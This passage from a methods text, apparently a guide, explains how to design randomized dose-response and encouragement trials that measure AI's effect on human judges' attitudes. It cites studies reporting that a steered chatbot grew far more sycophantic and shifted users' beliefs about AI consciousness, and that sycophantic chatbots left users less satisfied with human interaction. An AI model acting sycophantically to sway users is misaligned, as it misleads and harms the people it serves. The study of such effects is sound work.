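| 25% | 3.8 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.48 | −0.45 |

For these means, T is 2.52 for the straight line, 2.55 for the levelling-off curve and 0.73 for the peak. A single test at the 5% level would need a T of 1.96. With three tests, the threshold for the largest T is higher, but never more than 2.40, so the laboratory can conclude that the dose matters. Drug trials often test only for benefit, but judges can drift either way, so both thresholds are for two-sided tests. If the means had been 3, 5, 6 and 3, T would have been −0.44 for the straight line and 4.44 for the peak.

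The estimates are much less certain than the test. The straight line and the levelling-off curve fit the data almost equally well, but capping help at half of all cases would prevent about 1 point of drift on the straight line and about 0.3 on the other curve. The European Medicines Agency warns that samples large enough to detect a dose-response relationship are usually too small to estimate its shape or choose a dose. It asks for at least three doses, counting zero, for the test and four for the modelling, so the laboratory's design only just qualifies. The drug company's rules of thumb were three to seven candidate curves and four to seven doses above zero, spread over more than a tenfold range, whereas the laboratory's range of 25% to 100% is only fourfold.

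Testing for a signal can take surprisingly few people. *Efficacy and safety of eliapixant in endometriosis-associated pelvic pain* describes a trial with four candidate dose-response curves. Its planners expected 50 patients per dose to give about a 90% chance of detecting a signal. That figure depends on the effect size they hoped for and on a lenient one-sided significance threshold of 10%. A 2-point shift among judges whose scores vary by 10 is a small effect, and smaller effects take more people to detect.

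A significant result also doesn't show which doses matter, or even guarantee that drift rises with the dose. Koenig and colleagues describe a case where the lowest dose does harm and the others do nothing. Because the straight line gives the lowest dose a negative weight, its bad result counts as evidence of a rising trend. The same would happen in the laboratory's trial if help with a quarter of cases made judges much stricter and more help had no effect. Their remedy is to retest each dose together with every possible combination of the others, and to conclude that it has an effect only if all those tests are significant. Plotting the four means would also show the problem.

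### One trait at five strengths

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the most careful dose-response trial of an AI's effect on people's attitudes. The trial tested what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend by varying a trait called relationship-seeking, which includes warmth, humour, claims to have feelings and signs of personal interest in the user.

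They controlled it with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activations while it processes text. To make one, they collected thousands of pairs of answers, one relationship-seeking and one distant, and trained the vector to make the first kind more likely. A multiplier sets the strength. At +1 the vector is added once, at −1 it is subtracted once, and at 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. Written instructions gave coarser control and were easier to undo. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. The unsteered model also shifted, so the middle dose was less stable than the others.

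Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations with the multiplier set from −1.5 to +1.5. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and the answers stayed about equally coherent between −1 and +1. If the step from 0.5 to 1 had barely changed how the chatbot came across, or had made its answers incoherent, a bend in the main trial's response curve might only have reflected uneven steps in the dose.

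In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people in each. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. For each outcome, they compared linear, quadratic and cubic models.

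Many of the curves peaked at +0.5. People found the moderately friendly chatbot the most engaging, grew most attached to it, and were keenest to seek AI companionship in future. These ratings were lower at +1. Pooling the arms could hide a curved pattern like this. For example, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes at the end of the study saying goodbye to the chatbot. The goodbye rate was also raised at −1, so the two friendly arms together did not differ significantly from the two distant ones. The curve through all five arms still showed a significant effect of strength.

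Of the outcomes measured, belief in AI consciousness was the closest to an overseer's work. After a month, people who had talked to the friendly versions scored 4.93 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, on questions about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings than people who had talked to the distant ones. The effect rose roughly linearly with strength, although most participants still thought AI was not conscious. A judge who comes to believe that an AI can suffer might judge its conduct differently, but that belief is not itself a standard for how AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas with the chatbot each week, but left those results for another paper.

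The vector changed the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its friendliness. In benchmark tests, the rate of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial shows that steering the model changed people's beliefs, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's warmth from that of its agreeableness.

### One session against a month

In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same online pool had one session with the chatbot and, about five weeks later, answered the consciousness questions. Answers from people given the friendly and distant versions differed by only 0.88 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that a lasting change in beliefs about AI in general takes repeated exposure.

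Both the 4.93 and the 0.88 come from randomly assigning people to a strength, but nobody randomly assigned them to one session or a month of sessions. The gap of about 4 points is probably too large to be chance, judging by the reported p-values, but it could have causes other than the number of sessions. People who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks may be more open to its influence than people who sign up for one session. The daily users also answered on the day of their final session, while the others answered a month after their only one. A single session might have changed beliefs just as much on the day, with the effect fading before anyone measured it.

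A laboratory that wants to vary the number of sessions could avoid both problems by randomly assigning judges to daily sessions for a month, a single session at the start, or a single session on the last day. If all the judges score the anchor cases on the last day and again a month later, the laboratory can separate the effect of repetition from the effect of recency.

### An arm without AI

Everyone in the main steering trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how using any chatbot for a month compares with not using one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in a study of personal advice, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People in the three chatbot groups had 12 conversations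 over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). It also narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between their willingness to ask the AI for advice and their willingness to ask friends and family. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, the same size as the invented 2-point effect among the judges. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on intellectual humility, which is perhaps the measure closest to how someone reaches a judgement.

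The three chatbots can be ordered from challenging through neutral to sycophantic, but they aren't strictly doses. The researchers built them in different ways, and the two steps between them may not be equally large. Participants' ratings of how much each chatbot validated or challenged them could provide a rough scale, but comparing the arms in pairs is safer than fitting a slope.

People in the arm without AI also did less than people in the other arms. They only completed a survey at the start and another at the end, while the others spent three weeks writing about their dilemmas and answering questions about how they felt. Any difference between this arm and the others could come from that reflection as well as from the AI. In the AI arms, 15.7% of people didn't complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of the control group missed a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference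 in dropout, but their test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of the three AI arms with each other, which would leave out the control group. Judges in the laboratory's 0% arm are a better control because they judge the same cases on the same schedule as the other judges.

### Doses people choose for themselves

Researchers often assign the kind of AI interaction people have but let them decide how much of it to have. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation topic. People chose how long they talked, and their daily use averaged 5.3 minutes, ranging from 1 minute to almost 28.

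People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this pattern may not be a dose-response relationship. For example, someone whose relationship breaks down in the second week may become lonelier and talk to a chatbot more, and no measurement from before the study could have captured that. Fang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation, and note that without a group that used no chatbot, they cannot tell whether the average changes over the month came from the chatbot or from holidays and the season.

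The amount of use people choose can also bias the randomized comparison in such a study. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day and people assigned text used it for 4.4, so the assignment changed the dose. Fang and colleagues then compared voice with text among people with the same daily usage, and found that voice users were less lonely and less dependent. But six minutes a day is about average for a voice user and unusually high for a text user. Holding usage constant therefore compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent.

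Even if judges with help on every case ignore some of it, the main analysis should keep them in their assigned arms, as in the two-group comparison, rather than regroup them by actual use. To estimate the effect of the help they actually used, the laboratory can treat the assignment as an instrument, a method the next section explains.

### Doses that exist only on paper

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou et al., 2026) shows how far people's actual AI use can differ from the amount assigned. A Chinese medical-device company gave about 5,000 employees an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Few used it, so the company ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine for later ones.

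Three months into the mandate, about 41% of employees had still never used the assistant. Those who did use it mostly aimed for the required number of queries. Employees made exactly 200 queries in 12% of the months in which they were active, and no more than 220 in 95% of them. Usage more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers had the text of every query and found that 31% were either exact repeats of the employee's earlier queries or unrelated to work.

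In July the company halved the target, and its branches adopted the change at different times. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with those that hadn't, and estimated that the lower target cut usage by 28.7 queries per employee per month. Repeated or off-task queries accounted for 26.0 of that drop. Other queries fell by only 2.7, which is indistinguishable from no change. A researcher who treated the two targets as doses of 100 and 200 would have been comparing groups that did almost the same amount of useful work with AI, so a flat dose-response curve would not have shown that AI had no influence.

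Which queries count as exposure depends on the research question. Pasting in the same query ten times exposes a judge to very little. A long personal conversation is not work for the company, but it might well change someone's values. The quota itself also had an effect. Sales staff sold an estimated 7% more after it fell, perhaps because they wasted less time meeting it. A judge who resents the quota could score AI conduct more harshly, regardless of what the assistant said.

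The laboratory can avoid quotas by having its software show the assistant's assessment on the assigned share of cases. Judges may still skip past it, so the software should log how long the assessment stays on screen and whether judges open the reasoning behind it. The laboratory can run a short pilot to check that judges in the 50% arm read about twice as much AI output as those in the 25% arm.

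### Whether a gradient shows causation

When an outcome rises steadily with exposure, people often take that as a sign of causation. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), which lists a "biological gradient" among nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. Among British doctors, yearly deaths from lung cancer were 0.07 per thousand for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Any explanation other than smoking would need a cause that also becomes more common at each step.

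Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, argue that a dose-response gradient is weaker evidence than many people think, because confounding can easily produce one. In their simplified example, overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also spreads tuberculosis. Even if drinking had no effect on the disease, heavier drinkers would have more of it, because more of them live in crowded homes. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, still gives non-randomized studies extra credit for a gradient.

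Enthusiasm for AI could do the same among judges. Suppose judges choose their own share of assisted cases, and the assistant has no effect on anyone. The most enthusiastic judges choose the most help, but they would have become more lenient over the year even without it, because they follow the news about AI's successes. Drift scores might average 3 points among judges who choose no help, 4 among light users, 5 among moderate users and 7 among heavy users, even though the assistant caused none of the increase. When people choose their own dose, a gradient rules out only confounders that don't track the dose, and enthusiasm, the most worrying confounder, does track it.

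Random assignment removes that confounder, so a difference between even two arms is evidence of an effect. A gradient helps identify which part of the treatment is responsible. Judges in all three assisted arms attend the same training session and know that they have an assistant. If all three arms drift 2 points more than the unassisted arm, the training or the judges' expectations could be the reason, though help might also have its full effect at a low dose. If drift rises with the dose, something that increases with the dose must contribute. That could be exposure to the assistant's opinions, but judges with more help also get less practice at judging alone and may guess more easily what the laboratory expects to find.

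The absence of a dose-response relationship is weak evidence against an effect. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* gives the example of inhaled corticosteroids, which presumably help people with asthma although researchers have found no dose-response relationship with lung function.

If the effect of AI exposure falls at high doses, the AI may still be influencing judges. Hill wrote that the case against cigarettes would be "weakened, though not necessarily destroyed" if light smokers died more often than heavy ones, because the pattern would then need a more complicated explanation. Such an explanation is quite plausible for AI's effect on human attitudes. The friendliest chatbot in the steering trial put people off, and an assistant that comments on every case might make judges notice its habits and start to resist them. Suppose the assistant's arguments add 8 × dose points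 of leniency, where dose is the share of cases it comments on, and resistance takes away 8 × dose². The net effect is 1.5 points at a quarter of cases, 2 points at half and zero at all of them. A trial with only two arms, at 0% and 100%, would show no effect, although the assistant makes judges more lenient at every dose in between.

Someone can invent a story like this for any set of arm means, so the laboratory should include the peaked curve among its candidates before the trial and decide what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct. If resistance explains the downturn, judges in the 100% arm should reject the assistant's assessments more often than judges in the 50% arm. If they don't, the laboratory should check whether the more lenient judges in the 100% arm had quit.

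## Randomly encouraging judges to use AI

A laboratory can use software to set how much AI help judges get at work, but it can't control what they do on their own computers, and it may not want to force an assistant on people who dislike it. It can instead randomly assign some judges an encouragement, such as an invitation, payment or reminder, that makes them more likely to use AI without requiring it. The laboratory then uses the differences in AI use caused by the encouragement to estimate how AI use affects the judges' verdicts.

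Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges that, in its American survey data, AI use may shape attitudes to AI, or the reverse. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an elite college described what had influenced their AI use. Among those whose answers had a negative tone, 69% to 85% used AI for academic work, compared with 87% to 100% of those whose answers had a positive tone.

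Holland's *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models* (1988) uses the encouragement design to explain direct and indirect causation. An invitation to use AI can affect verdicts indirectly, by getting a judge to use it, or directly, for example by making the judge think that the laboratory likes AI. Economists call the invitation an instrument. Imbens and Angrist's *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (1994) gives the conditions under which the effect of an invitation reveals the effect of use, and for whom. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (1993; journal version 1996), which they wrote with Donald Rubin, examines what happens when these conditions fail.

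### Four ways to respond to an invitation

Suppose the laboratory picks 600 of its 1,200 judges at random and invites them to try an assistant. Over the year, 360 of the invited judges (60%) use AI, as do 120 of the other 600 (20%). The mean drift score is 4.0 points in the invited group and 2.4 in the other.

Judges fall into four types, depending on how encouragement affects whether they use AI. Compliers use AI only if they are encouraged to. Always-takers use it whether or not they are encouraged, and never-takers don't use it in either case. Defiers use it only if they are not encouraged.

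The laboratory sees only one of each judge's two possible choices, so it usually can't tell which type a judge is. An encouraged judge who uses AI, for example, could be a complier or an always-taker. But if there are no defiers, the laboratory can work out how common each type is. The 20% of unencouraged judges who use AI must be always-takers, and the 40% of encouraged judges who don't use it must be never-takers. Random assignment makes each type equally common in both groups on average, so the remaining 40% of judges are compliers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide to field experiments, uses the same subtraction.

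### Dividing one difference by another

The intention-to-treat effect is 4.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 points. The first stage, the difference in actual AI use that the random assignment produces, is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. To get from these to the effect of using AI, write each group's mean drift as a sum over the three types:

encouraged: 4.0 = 0.2 × A₁ + 0.4 × N₀ + 0.4 × C₁

not encouraged: 2.4 = 0.2 × A₁ + 0.4 × N₀ + 0.4 × C₀

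A₁ is the mean drift of always-takers, who use AI in both groups, and N₀ is the mean drift of never-takers, who use it in neither. C₁ and C₀ are the compliers' mean drift with and without AI. When we subtract the second line from the first, the always-takers and never-takers cancel out, leaving 1.6 = 0.4 × (C₁ − C₀). Therefore:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / first stage = 1.6 / 0.40 = 4.0 points

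The complier effect, also called the local average treatment effect, is the average effect of AI use on compliers. The calculation depends on five assumptions:

- The laboratory assigned the encouragement at random.
- The encouragement affects verdicts only by changing AI use. This is the exclusion restriction, and it is the reason A₁ and N₀ are the same in both lines.
- The first stage is not zero.
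- There are no defiers, an assumption that economists call monotonicity.
- Encouraging one judge does not affect another, which fails if, for example, judges pass the invitation on to colleagues.

Randomization guarantees only the first. Imbens and Angrist warn that even a randomly assigned instrument can violate the exclusion restriction.

The laboratory can learn more by looking at users and non-users separately. Suppose users average 6.0 points of drift in both groups, while non-users average 1.0 in the encouraged group and 1.5 in the other. The encouraged non-users are all never-takers, so N₀ is 1.0. Half of the non-users in the other group are never-takers and half are compliers, so those compliers must average 2.0.

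| Type of judge | Share | Drift without AI | Drift with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | unknown | 6.0 |
| Compliers | 40% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Never-takers | 40% | 1.0 | unknown |

Simply comparing all users with all non-users would have given a difference of 6.0 − 1.3 = 4.7 points. This is larger than the complier effect, partly because never-takers would have drifted less than compliers even if nobody had used AI.

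Background change was 2.0 points for compliers and 1.0 for never-takers. Nobody observed always-takers without AI, so estimating background change for the whole pool requires an assumption. If AI use adds 4.0 points for everyone, it accounts for 0.20 × 4.0 = 0.8 points of the unencouraged group's mean drift, and background change accounts for the remaining 1.6 points.

### When judges use AI in different amounts

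In 1995, Angrist and Imbens extended the method from treatments that people either take or don't to treatments that they take in different amounts, as judges may do with AI. The ratio then averages the effects of the extra steps in use that the encouragement caused. A judge who takes two extra steps counts twice as much as a judge who takes one, and a judge whose use doesn't change isn't counted.

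Suppose encouragement leads 30% of judges to go from no AI help to help with a quarter of their cases, which adds 2 points to their drift. It leads another 10% to go from help with half of their cases to help with all of them, which adds 1 point, or 0.5 per quarter of their cases. The rest don't change. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7 points, and average use rises by 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing the effect by the increase in use gives 5.6 points for going from no cases to all cases, or 1.4 per quarter. But no judge made that full change. The 5.6 is mostly extrapolated from the effect of the first quarter, and the true effect of going from no cases to all cases could be much smaller.

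The same method can correct the four-arm dose trial if judges ignore some of their help. Suppose judges offered help on 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of cases read it on 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of cases, and their mean drift is 3.0, 3.8, 4.6 and 5.0 points. Dividing the difference in drift between neighbouring arms by the difference in reading gives 4.0, 4.0 and 2.0 points for reading help on every case rather than none. The standard estimate, which uses the assigned dose as the instrument, is a weighted average of these three, 3.3 points. Imbens and Angrist showed that such weights are never negative under their conditions.

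Agents' use of an AI assistant varied widely in a large trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, which they could send, edit or ignore. Of these agents, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. On average, agents used it in 28.7% of a day's chats.

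Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Using it in every chat rather than none raised them by an estimated 0.184 points. No control agent had the assistant, so there could be no always-takers or defiers. However, few agents went from no use to full use, which is the change the second estimate describes.

It also gives more weight to those who used the assistant more. Agents in the lowest fifth of ratings before the trial used it in 39.3% of chats, compared with 18.3% for those in the highest fifth. Access appeared to raise ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and lower them by 0.28 in the highest. Part of that difference could be regression to the mean, since the equations that Ni and colleagues report don't include a separate time trend for each fifth.

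How researchers define use also matters. At Alibaba, an agent who read a draft and ignored it counted as a non-user for that chat. But an assistant's opinion may influence even a judge who rejects it.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave half of 7,137 office workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. Access cut the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. When the researchers defined users as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, they estimated that use saved 3.6 hours a week. Over 90% of workers with access used Copilot at least once, and counting all of them as users gives an estimate close to 1.3 hours. If light use also saves time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high because it attributes light users' savings to regular users.

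The same would happen in the laboratory. If 35% of encouraged judges and 10% of the others use AI for at least half of their cases, the first stage under that definition is 0.25, and the estimated complier effect rises from 4.0 to 6.4 points even though nobody's verdicts have changed. Average use is a safer measure because it also counts any extra use by always-takers in response to the invitation.

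### ChatGPT and political attitudes

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) used encouragement to study attitudes. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age people in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three writing and reading tasks, such as improving a harsh email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged 504 of these people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about AI and politics.

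People in the encouraged group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They also supported government-provided training more and placed themselves further to the political left. The researchers suspect that some of the shift to the left came from people trying to be consistent with the answers they had just given about social policy.

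These are intention-to-treat effects. The same researchers' *No Great Equalizer* (2023) reports that 69% to 74% of the encouraged group said they had used AI, depending on the task, compared with 6% to 8% of the other group. The first stage was therefore about 0.65, so the effects on compliers would be about one and a half times as large, or roughly 11 to 15 percentage points for the questions about threat and limits.

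Haslberger and colleagues dropped everyone who had not followed instructions instead of dividing by the first stage, and they describe the result as an upper bound on the effect of AI on task performance. On the email task, encouragement raised scores by 0.84 points on a five-point scale. Dropping people raised the estimate to 1.06, but dividing by the first stage gives 1.26, so 1.06 is not an upper bound. The few people who reported using ChatGPT despite the ban had low scores, probably because many of them were careless. Dropping them raises the control group's average, while similar people in the encouraged group stay in because they followed instructions.

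The study has two limitations as evidence about drift. People answered the questions right after the tasks, so their answers can't show whether the change lasted. The researchers also threatened to exclude people in the control group from the survey if they used ChatGPT. This kept the two groups' ChatGPT use very different, but it could also make AI seem more suspect, so some of the difference in attitudes may have come from the ban.

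### Invitations that hardly change use

With a standard deviation of 10 points, the invented intention-to-treat effect of 1.6 points has a standard error of 0.58. Dividing both by a first stage of 0.40 gives a complier effect of 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.8. If the first stage were 0.11, the standard error would be 5.2, and the laboratory would need about 13 times as many judges for the same precision.

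A first stage of 0.11 is realistic. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) studied 303 students in an econometrics course in Chile, for which he had built an AI assistant. Before the midterm exam, 101 randomly chosen students received three messages about the assistant. The others could still find it on the course website, because university rules did not allow him to withhold it from them. The messages raised the share of students who knew about the assistant by 21 percentage points, from 66%, and the share who used it by 11 points, from 51%.

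Midterm grades rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the main analysis, Gallegos divides this by the effect on awareness and estimates that knowing about the assistant raised grades by 0.25 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.54. Dividing by the effect on use gives 0.47, with a standard error of roughly 1. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether using the assistant helped students a great deal, did nothing or harmed them.

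With such a small first stage, even the standard error is unreliable. Researchers check for this with the F statistic, which for a single encouragement is the first stage divided by its standard error, then squared. A common rule of thumb is that F should be at least 10. In Gallegos's trial it was about 20 for awareness but only 3.4 for use. In the invented trial it is about 240.

When the first stage is weak, the denominator of the ratio can fall close to zero by chance, making the estimate enormous or changing its sign. The Anderson–Rubin method avoids dividing. To test whether AI use adds 4 points, the laboratory subtracts 4 from every user's drift score and compares the groups. If 4 is right, the groups should now differ only by chance. The laboratory repeats this for other values, and those it can't reject form the 95% interval. The interval for the effect of using Gallegos's assistant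 extends without limit in both directions, because the trial can't rule out that the messages had no effect on use.

A laboratory can increase the effect of encouragement on AI use by running the trial only among judges who don't yet use AI but might start. It can also offer set-up help or payment, or ask the unencouraged judges not to use AI for the year. In a pre-test, the British researchers tried a control group with no instructions about AI, but abandoned it partly because many of its members used ChatGPT.

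The experiment should also measure judges' use of AI tools from outside the laboratory. Before the final exam, Gallegos sent a second set of messages to a new random half of the students. These messages again raised use of the course assistant by 11 points, but about 95% of students already used some AI tool for studying, and that share did not change. Judges who respond to an invitation by switching from their own chatbot to the laboratory's may not have increased their exposure to AI.

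### When the invitation itself changes verdicts

An invitation could make judges feel that their employer approves of AI or plans to replace them. If this raises the drift score of everyone invited by 0.4 points, whether or not they use AI, the bias is less than a standard error of the intention-to-treat effect, but dividing by the first stage magnifies it. With a first stage of 0.40, the complier effect is too high by 0.4/0.40 = 1 point. With a first stage of 0.11, it is too high by 3.6 points, almost as large as the effect the laboratory is trying to measure.

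An offer of GPT-4 probably had a direct effect of this kind in a free online programming course. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues made the offer to 3,581 of 5,831 students, chosen at random, through an email and a new button on the course page. Only 14.2% of those students used GPT-4 before an optional exam nine days later. The exam was taken by 44.1% of the students who got the offer and 48.4% of the others.

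If the offer affected only the students who used GPT-4, then using it cut their exam participation by 4.3/0.142, or about 30 percentage points. Since 62.4% of users took the exam, this would mean that about 93% of them would have taken it without the offer. That is hard to believe, because fewer than half of the control group took the exam. More likely, the offer also discouraged some students who never opened GPT-4. Nie and colleagues suggest that it may have made students worry about finding programming jobs or feel inadequate next to a machine. Some students may also have switched to the public ChatGPT website, where the researchers couldn't see their AI use.

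The researchers did rely on the exclusion restriction for exam scores, where they thought it reasonable, though impossible to verify. They estimated that using GPT-4 raised users' scores by 6.9 points out of 100, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.1. But the offer had also changed who took the exam, so they had to predict the missing scores from students' other characteristics. A laboratory would face the same problem if its invitation led some judges to resign.

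The wording of the messages can matter a lot. Gallegos's second set told students to ask the assistant for step-by-step help and practice questions, and to check its answers. Like the first set, these messages raised use by 11 percentage points, but final exam grades rose by 0.22 standard deviations. Treating the messages as simple encouragement would imply that using the assistant raised grades by 0.22/0.11 = 2 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 97% of the class. The messages probably helped mainly by changing how students used the assistant, including those who would have used it anyway. Gallegos therefore treats exposure to the advice, rather than use of the assistant, as the cause in this part of his analysis.

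The laboratory's invitation should therefore contain little besides instructions for getting the assistant. It should not praise the assistant, claim that AI is safe or advise judges on how to assess cases. Ideally, it should come from a different department than the one that collects the anchor scores, so that judges are less likely to connect the invitation with the scoring.

A placebo encouragement can remove the effects of attention and payment from the comparison. The other 600 judges could get the same number of messages from the same sender, and be paid the same amount to try something unrelated to AI, such as a new timesheet tool. Gratitude for the money would then affect both groups alike. The placebo would not remove a reaction to the subject of AI.

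A placebo can be hard to arrange in a trial with strangers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers emailed scientists AI-written feedback on thousands of preprints. Scientists who were sent feedback revised their papers slightly more often than those who received nothing. The researchers acknowledge that any email might have reminded scientists of their papers, but they worried that recipients would dismiss an email without content as spam. Judges are more likely to read such an email because it would come from their employer.

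The laboratory can also test whether the invitation itself affects verdicts by sending it to a random half of the judges who can't use AI, for example because they handle confidential cases. If their verdicts change, their own AI use can't be the cause. Ni and colleagues ran a similar check on the Alibaba agents who had access to the assistant but never used it, and found no significant effect on the main outcomes. This is reassuring, but agents who ignore an assistant may also be the least likely to react to its presence.

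If some direct effect remains possible, the laboratory can report a range for the complier effect. If the direct effect is between −0.4 and 0.4 points, the complier effect is between (1.6 − 0.4)/0.40 = 3.0 and (1.6 + 0.4)/0.40 = 5.0 points, before allowing for chance error. With a first stage of 0.11 and the same estimate of 4.0, the range would be 0.4 to 7.6 points.

### Judges who do the opposite

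Defiers are rare when the encouragement is just easier access, but some people resent being pushed. Suppose the invitation raises AI use by 60 percentage points among 900 junior judges and lowers it by 20 points among 300 senior judges, who take it as pressure from management. Overall use still rises by 40 points, but the pool is 45% compliers, 5% defiers and 50% judges whose use doesn't change.

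If AI use adds 1 point of drift for the junior compliers and 9 points for the senior defiers, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0. The laboratory would find no effect, although AI makes all of these judges more lenient. Imbens and Angrist point out that such cancelling can even make the result negative. The cancelling would not be a problem if AI had the same effect on everyone, because the ratio would then give that effect even with defiers.

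Analysing the two groups separately solves the problem here. Among senior judges, the invitation lowers use by 0.20 and drift by 1.8 points, which gives the correct effect of −1.8/−0.20 = 9 points. Only adjusting for seniority in a single regression does not solve the problem. Słoczyński (2020) shows that groups of defiers can get negative weight if the regression assumes that the invitation changes use equally in every group. Letting the first stage differ between groups avoids this.

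Defiers are harder to deal with when the laboratory can't tell which groups contain them. *Relaxing monotonicity in the identification of local average treatment effects* (Huber and Mellace, 2012) shows that researchers can still estimate the complier effect under a weaker condition that permits some defiers.

Data can also expose a violation. If the exclusion restriction holds and there are no defiers, the encouraged group has the same always-takers as the unencouraged group, plus compliers who now use AI. So if the groups are equally large, the encouraged group should, apart from chance, have at least as many AI users in every range of drift scores. If 30 AI users in the unencouraged group drift by more than 10 points but only 12 in the encouraged group do, at least one assumption is probably wrong. Mourifié and Wan (2014) turned this idea into a formal test in *Testing Local Average Treatment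 Effect Assumptions*. Data can pass the test even when the assumptions fail, because a small direct effect or a few defiers may not be enough to reverse the counts.

Encouragements that depend on other people's discretion are riskier. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Even if applicants see an official at random, the stricter one will probably accept some people whom the other would reject. A laboratory that randomly assigned judges to team leaders, some keener on AI than others, would have the same problem, because a less keen leader might let some judges use AI whom a keener one would refuse.

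### Whether compliers are the judges who matter

The complier effect applies to people whose behaviour an invitation can change. This is the effect a laboratory needs to know when deciding whether to promote its assistant. A laboratory worried about judges who already use AI all day needs to know the effect on always-takers, and a laboratory planning to make AI compulsory also needs to know the effect on never-takers.

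The laboratory can't identify most individual compliers, but it can describe them as a group by comparing first stages across subgroups. In the British experiment, encouragement raised ChatGPT use on the email task by 67 percentage points overall, by 71 points among people under 36 and by 50 points among those over 50. People over 50 therefore made up only about 14% of the compliers, although they were 18% of the sample.

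The gap could be larger among judges. Suppose encouragement raises AI use by 16 percentage points among the 300 strictest judges and by 48 points among the other 900. The strict judges are a quarter of the pool but only a tenth of the compliers. If AI use adds 10 points of drift for strict compliers and 3.3 for the rest, the overall complier effect is still 4.0. Weighting the two groups by their share of the pool would give 5.0. The laboratory can reweight this way if it has enough strict judges to estimate their effect separately, but it must assume that strict compliers resemble the strict judges who ignored the invitation.

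Without such an assumption, the laboratory can learn little from the trial about the average effect on all 1,200 judges, because nobody observed never-takers with AI or always-takers without it. Suppose each type started the year at an average of 52 on the scale from 0 to 100. If the unobserved scores could fall anywhere on the scale, the average effect could be anything from −28 to 32 points. If the laboratory assumes that AI use adds between 0 and 8 points for never-takers and always-takers, the range narrows to 1.6 to 6.4 points.

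The laboratory can learn about more of its judges by randomizing the strength of the encouragement. Suppose a third group is invited to use AI and also paid for using it, and that 80% of the group does so and the group's mean drift is 4.6 points. Its use is then 20 percentage points higher than in the group that was only invited, and its mean drift is 0.6 points higher. The effect on judges who use AI only when paid is therefore 0.6/0.20 = 3.0 points, compared with 4.0 for those who needed only an invitation. This again assumes that the money itself doesn't make anyone more lenient, so the invitation-only group should receive the same payment for something unrelated.

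## Starting exposure at different random dates

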